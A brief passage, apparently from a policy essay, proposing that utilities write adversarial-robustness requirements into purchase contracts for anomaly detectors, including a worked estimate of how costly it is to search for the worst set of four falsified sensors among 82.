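A utility on either side of the Atlantic can use its purchase contract to fill this gap. The contract might require the detector to catch 60% of abnormal readings even if an attacker who knows the model falsifies any four of its 82 sensors. It would also have to specify how to search for the worst four, since there are about 1.7 million combinations and testing them all on a single recording, at one second each, would take 20 days.
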